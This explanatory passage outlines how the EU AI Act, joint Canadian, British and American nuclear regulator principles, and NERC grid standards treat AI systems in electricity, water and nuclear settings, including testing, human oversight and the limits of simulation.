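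The European Union's AI Act, a binding law in force since August 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Developers of such systems must set measures and thresholds in advance and test the systems against them. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Nothing in these duties makes passing a simulation sufficient. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. An AI model that advises on routine switching might not count as a safety component, because the Act's preamble describes these as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property.

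In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint, non-binding principles for AI in nuclear plants. Under these principles, the care an AI system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy, so a model that summarises maintenance records would need less evidence than one that adjusts a reactor.

Rules for power grids come closest to accepting simulation, because operators can't test the N-1 rule by disconnecting every line in turn. NERC's mandatory standards require transmission operators to ensure that someone assesses the grid at least every 30 minutes, using current data to evaluate its present state and the effects of possible failures. Those effects can only be calculated. But the operator remains responsible for keeping the real grid within its limits, whether a person or an AI model proposed the action.
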